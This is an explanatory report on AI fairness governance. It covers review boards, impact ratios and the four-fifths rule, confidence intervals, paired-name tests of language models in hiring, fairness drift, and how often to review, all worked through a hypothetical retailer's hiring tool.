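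The employees who carry out an internal audit share an interest with the company whose product they test, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) class internal audits as self-assessment without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. They propose that outside auditors examine the internal team's evidence, which would make it useful even to people who do not trust that team.

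### How a review board works

Some cases are too serious or too unusual for one compliance officer to settle, and many organisations send them to a review board. Spink and Davis cite surveys in which between a third and just over half of respondents said their organisation had a dedicated AI board or committee. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) give the most detailed account of such boards in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom described a board at their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

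The boards differed in which cases they reviewed. Four reviewed every algorithm, two reviewed only documentation, one selected cases by risk, and one examined a system in development only when asked. A board that waits for requests will tend to miss careless teams, because they are less likely to ask for a review. Microsoft instead requires teams to notify its Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. These include uses that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. A hiring tool would plausibly qualify because it could affect life opportunities.

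Membership ranged from clinicians alone to a mix of privacy, legal, technical and operational staff. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main jobs came first. The committee at the University of California, Irvine's health system includes medical, nursing, compliance, legal and operational leaders. Its head told Becker's Hospital Review (*Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?*) that everyone responsible for using, implementing, maintaining or governing a tool has a seat. This kind of committee will know how the tool works on the wards, but it also gives votes to people who may want the tool approved. The retailer could have its head of recruitment speak about the hiring tool and then leave before the vote.

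The documents a review board receives matter as much as its members. A sponsored article from the American Hospital Association describes a committee that starts with a request form covering the tool's expected benefits, risks, data sources, human oversight and business owner. The vendor answers a separate questionnaire, which includes questions on bias testing. For the hiring tool, the board would also need the test results by age and the compliance officer's objections in his own words, because a summary by the product manager would give the board only her version of the dispute.

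Five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead, though their voting rules differed. Where approval must be unanimous, one worried member can block a launch, but under majority voting the business members may outvote her. The other three boards could only advise. Duke University (2024) notes that in health systems the decision may rest with senior leadership or with the individual business owners who buy and implement a tool. Whoever decides should have to give written reasons for rejecting the board's advice, just as an executive would for overruling an owner.

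Past decisions can make later ones more consistent, provided the board records its reasons along with its verdicts. Suppose the retailer's warehouse division proposes a different CV-scoring tool in September. The board's secretary finds the earlier case, in which the board required recruiters to read the CVs below the cut-off. The board can impose the same condition or write down why this case is different, perhaps because the new vendor has supplied test results by age. If the board decides the earlier condition was a mistake, it should reopen the first case too, so that two similar tools don't operate under different rules only because one was reviewed first.

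### Central, local and mixed designs

A retailer with several divisions can run one board for the whole company or let each division have its own. A single board can apply the same criteria to every case and compare each system with the others. It may also delay decisions, and its members may know little about how hiring works in a warehouse. Local boards are quicker and better informed, but their standards can diverge without anyone noticing.

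Spink and Davis favour central authority over high-risk uses and describe a mixed design for large organisations, in which a central body sets the criteria, keeps the register and decides high-risk cases, while business units approve the rest within agreed limits. They cite the Australian financial regulator's review of 624 AI uses at 23 firms, in which the more mature firms took a centralised approach and the less mature ones generally did not. This is weak evidence that central boards work better, because the regulator treated central oversight as a mark of maturity.

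The mixed design depends heavily on how divisions classify their own systems. A manager who wants a quick approval has a reason to call her hiring tool low-risk. Spink and Davis recommend explicit, verifiable triggers for sending a case to the central body, such as when a system automates significant decisions. The central body can also re-examine a random sample of cases that the divisions approved themselves, and occasionally send the same file to two local boards to see whether they agree.

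Centralising does not remove the problem entirely, because a central board may divide its reviews among small groups, which can disagree as easily as local boards. Two interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that their boards of 12 or more members delegated reviews to groups of three or four.

### What practitioners thought made boards succeed

When Hadley and colleagues asked what internal AI governance needed to succeed, ten of the 17 interviewees mentioned integration with existing institutional bodies or methods. In finance, algorithm review fitted into banks' existing risk management. Six mentioned support from leaders, which often brought staff and money, and three considered it the most important factor. The most common difficulty, raised by 13, was tension between responsible AI and profit, partly over the speed of review. One finance interviewee said low-risk approvals could be almost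 instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month, while one in health described a full process that could last more than a year.

These conditions are plausible, but the study measured what people believed, not what happened to the systems. Hadley and colleagues approached 35 people, partly through conferences and social media, and chose technical staff, who may not have known what happened elsewhere in their organisations. They conducted the interviews between July and September 2023. They conclude that review boards are among the more impactful forms of internal governance, but their evidence shows only that practitioners used and preferred them. Nobody compared the fairness of systems with and without board review.

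### Whether a board changes anything

A review board can meet every month, keep careful minutes and still approve every system without changes. Sociologists call the wider pattern symbolic compliance. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI could serve as marketing or performance, and six named enforcing responsibility as a challenge.

The boards' own measures of success could not settle the matter. Some counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and no interviewee could give a clear threshold for success. One finance board measured success by the absence of public failures, which could also result from luck. Two boards came closer by counting problems caught before deployment or findings left unresolved past their deadlines. The lack of measurement extends beyond review boards. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies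 of accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring them. The studies often called for human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to overrule.

A board that rarely refuses proposals may still influence them. If the product manager expects hard questions about older applicants, she may correct the cut-off before she submits the file, and the board will then approve it unchanged. To detect this effect, the retailer has to keep the results of the first test as well as those in the final submission. It can then record what happened to each case between that test and launch.

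| Sign of influence | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Cases in which the board changed a system's design, settings or use | Trivial edits inflate the total |
| Delayed | Launches held until the owner met a condition | A backlog of cases looks like scrutiny |
| Refused | Cases the board stopped | Teams may drop weak proposals before the vote |
| Overruled | Board decisions that an executive reversed | A timid board is never overruled |
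| Conditions kept | Conditions that someone other than the owner verified | Easy conditions produce a high score |

Suppose the retailer's board decides 40 cases in a year. It approves 24 unchanged, alters ten, delays four and refuses two, so it appears to have influenced 16 cases, or 40%. But seven of the ten alterations only corrected paperwork, and one delay occurred because the board cancelled a meeting. That leaves eight cases, or 20%, in which the board affected what the retailer did. There is no correct percentage, and a target would encourage reviewers to invent objections. But a board that has altered nothing for two years should be able to point to improvements that teams made before submitting their files.

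Published figures more often describe workload than outcomes. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These totals show that the process operates at scale, but not how many products changed. Microsoft has also said that it declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. At Duke University's health system, developers must pass checkpoints that can stop a model. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that 52 models are under that process, which is also a measure of workload.

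One large health system has published something closer to a record of decisions. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications. The health system used "retirement" for software it no longer needed and counted removal for errors or poor performance separately, so the retirements are not evidence that reviewers caught a fault. The non-deployment is the only one of the 13 outcomes in which an application did not go into use, and the totals don't show whether reviewers changed any of the ten deployments beforehand.

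## What a fairness review measures and how it reaches a decision

A board needs a review result before it can alter or refuse a system, and that result depends heavily on decisions the reviewer makes before calculating anything. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether its hiring tool treats two ethnic groups, A and B, alike. Over the past year, 400 people from group A and 100 from group B applied through the tool.

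### Before the calculation

The reviewer first writes down which decision she is reviewing. Here it is the tool's decision to forward a CV to a recruiter, not the later job offer. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that a model's figures may show who was ranked highly but not who was offered a job or accepted it. Both work for an auditing company that sells broader tests, but their point holds because recruiters can widen or close a gap that the tool created.

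Next she writes down which groups she will compare, how she will learn which group each applicant belongs to, and the smallest group for which she will calculate a separate figure. She also chooses the measure and the action threshold, which is the result at which the retailer must act. She dates and files these choices before she opens the results.

Finally, she specifies the data, which should come from the retailer's own use of the tool over a stated period, because another employer will have different applicants and may use a different cut-off score. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit containing little or none of its own data (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino add that the law sets no date range or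 location for the data, and they recommend using only the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The tool forwarded 200 of the 400 applicants in group A, a selection rate of 0.50, and 41 of the 100 in group B, a rate of 0.41. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for B = 0.41 ÷ 0.50 = 0.82

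A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The tool passes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. If the tool had forwarded two fewer people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.78 and it would have failed.

The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued in 1978 to settle their disagreements over employment tests. Under the text the EEOC (2024) publishes, a difference below the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A difference above the threshold may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. The guidelines cover race, sex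 and ethnic group but not age, so the retailer can use the rule only as a benchmark for its older applicants.

Raghavan and Kim show in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a ratio of 0.8 has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though developers often treat it as one. US courts have generally declined to treat the ratio as decisive, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Even if the statistical gap is convincing, the employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can then reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have served as well.

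The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US Justice Department, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the EEOC's summary, rescission would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Experts told Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, that employers should not treat the federal shift as permission to abandon adverse-impact analysis. New York's law still requires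 impact ratios, though it does not set a minimum.

### How much chance could explain

The tool would give the same CV the same score every time, but the retailer had no control over which 100 people from group B applied that year. A different 100 would have produced a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

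For a ratio of two rates, the usual approach is to work with logarithms. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/41 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/400) ≈ 0.13

Multiplying 0.13 by 1.96 gives about 0.255. Dividing and multiplying 0.82 by e^0.255 gives an interval from roughly 0.64 to 1.06. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects group B at less than two-thirds of group A's rate, and with one that slightly favours group B.

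Raghavan and Kim use an example to show how much the number of applicants matters. Two firms each hired 30% of the men who applied and 20% of the women, so the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's was 0.67 at both. The first firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had ten. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even at the first firm, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if men and women were equally likely to be hired.

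### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants skip questions about ethnicity. Suppose another 30 people applied to the retailer without answering. Leaving them out could change the result, because people who expect discrimination may be more likely to skip the question.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the missing people could move the figure. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown, *b*<sub>app</sub> the number known to belong to group B, and *b*<sub>sel</sub> the number of those whom the tool selected. The selection rate for group B then lies within these bounds:

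*b*<sub>sel</sub> ÷ (*b*<sub>app</sub> + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*b*<sub>sel</sub> + *x*) ÷ (*b*<sub>app</sub> + *x*)

At the lower bound, all 30 belong to group B and the tool rejected every one of them, which gives 41 ÷ 130, or 0.315. At the upper bound, all 30 belong to group B and the tool forwarded every one, which gives 71 ÷ 130, or 0.546. Dividing both by group A's rate of 0.50 produces an impact ratio anywhere from 0.63 to 1.09. (Above 1, group B would be the most selected group, and the reviewer would calculate group A's ratio instead.)

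Gerchick and colleagues deliberately chose this extreme assumption, partly because it was the least restrictive they considered. They acknowledge that missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tested a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. Six of the retailer's 30 missing applicants would then belong to group B, and the range would narrow to 0.77–0.89. In the New York audits they studied, the milder assumption reduced the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 from 70% to 28%.

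The retailer can do better than either assumption, because it knows what the tool decided for the 30 people whose ethnicity is unknown. Suppose the tool forwarded 14 of them and rejected 16. The worst case for group B is that all 16 rejected applicants belonged to it and all 14 successful ones belonged to group A. Group B's rate would then be 41 ÷ 116 and group A's 214 ÷ 414, a ratio of 0.68. In the opposite case, the two rates would be almost identical. The range of 0.68 to 1.00 is still wide, and it does not account for chance.

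She could also estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, but this would add new errors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules prohibit inferred data in a bias audit. The easiest improvement may be to ask the 30 people again and explain why she needs the information.

### Reaching and recording a decision

The reviewer now has a ratio of 0.82 that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.06. Her conclusion depends on where the burden of proof lies. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. The tool passes if the retailer presumes it is fair until the data show otherwise, because the interval includes 1. It fails if the retailer presumes it is unfair until the data show a ratio of at least 0.8, because the interval extends well below 0.8. New York's rules require enough data for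 a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption to use, so two auditors could follow them and disagree.

The presumption should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A false alarm leads the retailer to investigate needlessly, while a missed problem can deny jobs to group B applicants every week without their knowing. That favours making the tool's owner show that it is fair. But a strict version would be unworkable. If the ratio stayed at 0.82 and the mix of applicants stayed the same, the retailer would need more than 10,000 group B applicants before the lower end of the interval rose above 0.8.

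The reviewer therefore leaves the finding open. She asks the product manager to have recruiters read a sample of the rejected CVs from both groups, and to find out the ethnicity of as many of the 30 as possible. Because the finding could otherwise stay open for years, she also sets a date by which the manager must decide, using whatever evidence is available by then.

The reviewer records the four original counts as well as the ratio of 0.82, because nobody can recalculate an interval from the ratio alone. Her file also includes the tool's version and cut-off, the dates the data cover, anyone she left out and why, the thresholds she set in advance, and the reasons for her decision. Another reviewer should be able to reproduce the ratio from the file and see which parts of the decision relied on judgement.

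### How two honest reviewers reach opposite verdicts

Two competent reviewers could apply the four-fifths rule to the retailer's tool in good faith and still disagree.

| Choice | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Everyone forwarded: 0.82, pass | Capable applicants forwarded: 0.73, fail |
| Comparison group | B against A: 0.82, pass | B against a group of ten people: 0.59, fail |
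| How finely to divide groups | All of B: 0.82, pass | Women in B: 0.64, fail |
| Period | Whole year: 0.82, pass | Last six months: 0.72, fail |

For the second measure, recruiters read all 500 CVs without seeing names or scores, and judged 240 people in group A and 60 in group B capable of doing the job. The tool had forwarded 180 of the 240 (75%) but only 33 of the 60 (55%). This measure tests more directly whether the tool fails to forward capable applicants in group B, provided the recruiters' judgement is sound.

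The comparison group is a third ethnic group of ten people, seven of whom the tool forwarded. The rule compares every group with the one selected at the highest rate, so these ten people set the standard for the other 500, and even group A fails to meet it. New York allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and ten of 510 is just under that limit. Leaving them out removes an unreliable comparison, but very small groups may then never receive a result of their own. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exclusion for that reason.

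The women's figure comes from dividing group B by sex. The tool forwarded 16 of the 50 women and 25 of the 50 men, while women and men in group A both had a rate of 0.50. The six-month figure reflects a decline during the year. The tool forwarded 23 of 50 group B applicants in the first half and only 18 of 50 in the second, while group A's rate did not change. Each result depends on only 50 people, so it could be an early warning or due to chance.

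The cut-off score matters too, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) found with real hiring data in *Local Law 144*. For tools that give scores, New York's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The researchers, who worked for the auditing firm Holistic AI, used a recruitment company's scores from ten models for about 77,000 candidates. The company's own cut-off was 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared the two cut-offs for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons.

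For at least one group, four of the 20 models passed the four-fifths rule at the median but failed it at the real cut-off, or the reverse. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off the company used. In another, the median wrongly indicated a failure for Asian candidates, whose ratio was just under 0.8 at the median and 0.91 at the real cut-off.

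Filippi and colleagues proposed two measures that cover every possible cut-off. One is the average impact ratio across all cut-offs, and the other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The two can also give different results. In the first model, the average ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.83, but the ratio was at least 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. Where an employer already knows its cut-off, the researchers recommend testing that one, which is simpler and describes what happens to applicants.

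A dishonest reviewer can exploit the same freedom, a practice that Gerchick and colleagues call "discrimination-hacking".

### What a written protocol should fix

A protocol should settle in advance every choice that affects the measured result and doesn't require knowledge of the particular case. For the hiring tool, these choices include the step under review, the groups and their minimum size, the comparison group, the measure, the cut-off actually used, the period, the treatment of applicants whose group is unknown, the method for calculating intervals, and the thresholds. If the warehouse division reviews its own CV-scoring tool under the same protocol, the board can compare the two results. Without a shared protocol, the results might differ only because the reviewers made different choices.

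A gap in selection rates cannot be explained in advance. Suppose the retailer held a job fair in a neighbourhood where many group B families live, and 40 people without retail experience applied as a result. Group B's selection rate would fall even if the tool had not changed. The federal guidelines allow for unusual applicant pools like this, but a reviewer has to know about the fair to recognise one. She also has to judge whether the job requires experience, since a requirement that excludes most of one group may itself be the problem.

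This leaves room for abuse, because an owner who dislikes a result can nearly always find something unusual about the year. Two rules in the protocol can limit the abuse. The reviewer always reports the standard result first, even if she thinks it misleading, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to supply evidence. For example, they might test whether the ratio returns to its earlier level when the 40 people from the fair are removed, since the fair is not the explanation if it doesn't.

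Some departures from the protocol should lead to a new one. If the retailer replaces a cut-off with a ranked list, a selection rate no longer describes what the tool does, because recruiters will give most of their attention to people near the top. The reviewer should commit to a ranking measure before the next review. She should also run the old and new measures side by side once, so that a change of method does not look like a change in the tool.

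### The case against a single fixed threshold

A fixed threshold is easy to apply, everyone knows it in advance, and a manager cannot lower it to rescue a product. The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at first, and the rule is reasonable for that purpose. A threshold becomes a problem when a company relies on it alone to make the final decision.

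A threshold of 0.8 produces many false alarms when numbers are small. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated groups that did not differ, and the rule still often indicated adverse impact. False alarms become more common as a tool becomes more selective. If a tool gives everyone in groups of 400 and 100 the same chance of being forwarded, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about one time in 20 when the tool forwards half of the people, and about half the time when it forwards a tenth.

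With large numbers, the same threshold misses real gaps. If the retailer had ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.82 and the tool would still pass. But the interval would narrow to about 0.76–0.89, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap. At group A's rate, the tool would have forwarded 90 more people from group B.

Developers may also treat the threshold as a target while building a model. Raghavan and Kim worry more about this than about comparing selection rates after the fact, which they accept can help to diagnose discrimination. A vendor could raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.81 by forwarding a few more group B applicants at random, without making the tool any better at recognising the good ones. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining selection rates with other tests, since a developer can examine a model before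 release in ways that aren't possible when only the hiring records remain.

One alternative is to ask separately how large the gap is and how certain it is. The retailer might adopt these rules:

- If the whole interval lies below 1, the owner must explain the gap, even when the ratio is above 0.8.
- If the ratio is below 0.8, the owner must investigate, even when chance could explain it.
- If neither applies but the interval extends below 0.8, the finding stays open until a fixed date.

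Group B's result falls under the third rule. Under the new cut-off, the older applicants in the retailer's latest quarter had a ratio of 0.76, with an interval of about 0.56 to 1.03, so their result falls under the second. The two results are about equally uncertain, but a single pass mark would have accepted one and rejected the other. The rules still contain fixed numbers, and a company could reasonably choose different ones for a tool that decides who gets medical care, but they change the consequence of crossing a line to a duty to look further. How often the retailer should review also depends on how soon it will have enough applicants to close an open finding.

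### How common local bias testing is

Hospitals provide some of the best figures on how many organisations test AI for bias on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., Health Affairs, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had tested them for bias.

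Most of the hospitals with models got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. A vendor's test on other hospitals' patients may not apply locally, for the same reason that another employer's data may mislead the retailer. But hospitals were most likely to test locally if they built their own models, belonged to larger health systems, or had high operating margins. The hospitals with the fewest resources were therefore the least likely to test locally, though their patients may need it most.

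The US health department's technology office analyzed the following year's survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and about three-quarters of those reported evaluating it for bias. This suggests that testing is spreading, although some of the increase may arise because the two analyses counted differently. Both also rely on hospitals' own reports, so a hospital could answer yes whether it carefully compared error rates or only glanced at average scores. The percentages also do not show what hospitals did about any gaps they found.

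### Reviews of general-purpose language models

A hiring tool makes one kind of decision about people whose details the employer holds. A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, such as writing a reference or summarising a medical letter. Reviewers often have no selection rate to calculate, and the model's developer usually doesn't know users' ethnicity or age. Reviewers therefore tend to create their own test cases. They give the model two versions of a text that differ only in a detail suggesting a person's group, such as a name, and compare the answers.

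Suppose the retailer asks a language model whether to interview each of 500 applicants, then repeats the exercise with different names on the same CVs. The model recommends 200 people under the first set of names and 190 under the second. The reviewer should also count the individual CVs whose result changed. If 25 people lost an interview and 15 gained one, 40 results changed, although the totals differ by only 10. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so she needs to run the first version twice. If about 40 results change between those two runs, the new names probably had little effect.

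This kind of test isolates the effect of the name, which an impact ratio cannot do, but it will miss other sources of unfairness. A model that marks down anyone with a career break would give both versions of each CV the same score and could still reject far more women than men. The retailer therefore needs both the paired test and an impact ratio calculated from its real applicants.

The wording around the CV can also change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on hiring decisions, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Earlier work had suggested that simply telling a model not to discriminate could remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction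 to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, even when the models were told not to discriminate. Where there was a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

A developer's general fairness score may therefore reveal little about how a model will behave under one employer's instructions. The retailer would have to test the model with the exact prompt its recruiters use and treat a rewritten prompt as a new version of the tool.

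## How often to review

A fairness review describes a tool as people used it during one period. No review before launch could have detected the decline in group B's selection rate from the first half of the retailer's year to the second. Fairness drift is a change over time in how a deployed system's results or errors differ between groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists fairness drift among the unsolved problems of maintaining medical AI, along with the question of when a hospital should pause a tool because of it.

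### What changes after release

Applicants can change while the software stays the same, as they did after the retailer's job fair. Suppose a tool forwards 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the rest, and the capable share of older applicants falls from 20% to 10%. The tool then forwards 26% of older applicants instead of 32%. If the rate for younger applicants stays at 50%, the impact ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.52, although the error rates have not changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, under this kind of shift, some fairness measures stay constant while others can drift. If selection rates move but error rates don't, the reviewer should check whether the applicants have changed before attributing the difference to the model.

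New equipment can change the data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of a screening tool that researchers had tuned on data eight years older than the trial data. Changes in the type of X-ray machine doubled the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests. If clinics in poorer areas replaced their machines later than others, recall rates could also come to differ between groups of patients.

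Vendors also replace models, and a new version can reverse an old bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models, each on 24,024 pairs of job applications with the names changed. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini favoured typically Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. Only one of the 14 models dated from 2023, so its bias may not be typical of that generation, but an employer who had upgraded from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have been guarding against the wrong bias. Newer models are not always fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in characters invented by five OpenAI models. On most measures, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

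Finally, an organisation may start using a tool for a new purpose. Barcelona's public employment agency searches for candidates on a commercial platform, and its analysts draw up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. For jobs paying under €15,000, women and men were about equally likely to be shortlisted. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the impact ratio for women was 0.79. An agency that tested only low-paid jobs and then moved into better-paid work would have had no warning of that gap.

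### Studies of fairness drift

In the longest study of fairness drift, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the first year's data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter for the next ten years, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They left one set of models unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

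Fairness drifted in some comparisons but not in others. The unchanged pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but faster for Black patients, so a racial gap grew. The readmission model also got worse overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three unchanged models.

Recalibration did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. It made the pneumonia model more accurate for Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them. It returned the accuracy gap between women and men almost to its original size for readmission, reduced it for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. One gap had narrowed without recalibration, because the pneumonia model's risk estimates got worse for men and stayed steady for women. Recalibration improved the estimates more for men than for women, which left a larger gap than leaving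 the model unchanged would have. This is a reason to check each group's results as well as the difference between them.

Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory. They examined many measures, 91% of the patients were men, and the sample was too small to study racial groups other than Black and white patients. They also built the models for research, so no patient's care depended on them. But the study shows that overall performance is a poor guide to fairness. *Time to Fake It* (2026) reports the same for software that detects faked images. After researchers retrained detectors on images from eleven generators in turn, fairness sometimes worsened substantially on test images where accuracy had fallen only slightly.

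In the Barcelona records, by contrast, the gap in shortlisting between men and women narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, though nobody had documented any retraining or deliberate correction. Over the same period the shortlisting rate roughly halved for both sexes, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so it accounts for more than half of the narrowing. The rest could come from the candidates, the platform or the analysts, and the data cannot separate them. An auditor who visited only once would have reported a serious problem in 2017 but a minor one in 2022.

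### Scheduled, triggered and continuous review

| | Scheduled review | Triggered review | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A date | An event, such as a new version or a complaint | Each new decision, or a frequent automatic check |
| What it finds best | Slow changes and problems nobody has reported | Sudden changes with a known cause | Large changes in a measure that someone chose beforehand |
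| What it misses | Faults that arise just after a review, until the next one | Changes that nobody notices or announces | Groups and harms outside the chosen measure |

Triggered review is efficient when somebody knows about the change. If the vendor announces a new model on Monday, the retailer can test it that week instead of waiting for the annual review. But vendors can also update a model without telling anyone. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied this problem in language models that companies use to grade other AI products. Li had the model regrade a fixed set of human-graded examples at regular intervals. Because the examples never changed, a lasting shift in the grades had to come from the model. The method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. The retailer could do much the same by keeping 200 old CVs and rescoring them every month, which would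 give it a trigger that doesn't depend on the vendor announcing updates.

Continuous monitoring, as NIST defines it, includes checks at a set frequency as well as in real time. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide in advance what the software will calculate. For example, the Barcelona records contained almost nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Employers or the platform may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. In either case, software that compares the age groups in the records won't detect a missing group.

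Some measures also arrive too late for continuous monitoring to help much. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of medical AI, notes that other signs of drift can appear before delayed outcome data reveal a decline. A hiring tool's selection rates are available the same day, but an employer may wait a year for supervisors' ratings that show whether the tool chose well.

Automatic alarms can miss a fault even in the measure they track. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a common type, which adds up the amounts by which a fairness gap exceeds a limit and sounds when the total is large enough. The researchers simulated a gradual worsening in 21 combinations of model and dataset. The alarm sounded almost immediately in nine, where an earlier correction had never brought the gap below the limit. In five it sounded seven or eight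 steps into the change, and in seven it never sounded. One of those seven gaps had grown from 0.01 to about 0.13, above the limit of 0.1, but had not stayed there long enough to trigger the alarm. Because the researchers chose the size of each fault, these counts don't measure how often real tools drift. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) found, in simulated patient data, that an alarm threshold tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another.

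A schedule still matters when nobody complains. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, not the selection rates of two groups, so even a large gap can produce no complaints. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* uses the term "silent failure" for a medical tool that keeps running normally while gradually becoming less useful. A lack of complaints or notices can also mean that the triggers for review have failed, perhaps because the complaints address stopped working or the vendor's notices go to someone who has left. At a scheduled review, reviewers can check whether the triggers work and whether the chosen groups and measures still suit the way people use the tool.

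The three approaches work best together. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a system that allocated shifts to 156 nurses in Taiwan. Software checked the model for drift every week and raised an alert when a fairness measure crossed its limit. A committee that included an elected nurse reviewed the alerts monthly, so an alert could still wait up to a month. A full fairness audit took place every quarter. Galdón-Clavell likewise recommends continuous evaluation in addition to periodic audits.

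### Speed against certainty

Suppose a large employer's tool makes 1,000 decisions a month and a fault takes one month to repair. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any time, the next review is on average half an interval away. With annual reviews, the faulty tool therefore runs for six months before the review and one month during the repair, making about 7,000 decisions. Quarterly reviews shorten the wait to a month and a half and reduce the number of decisions to about 2,500. Monthly reviews would reduce the number only to about 1,500, because most of the delay would then come from the repair.

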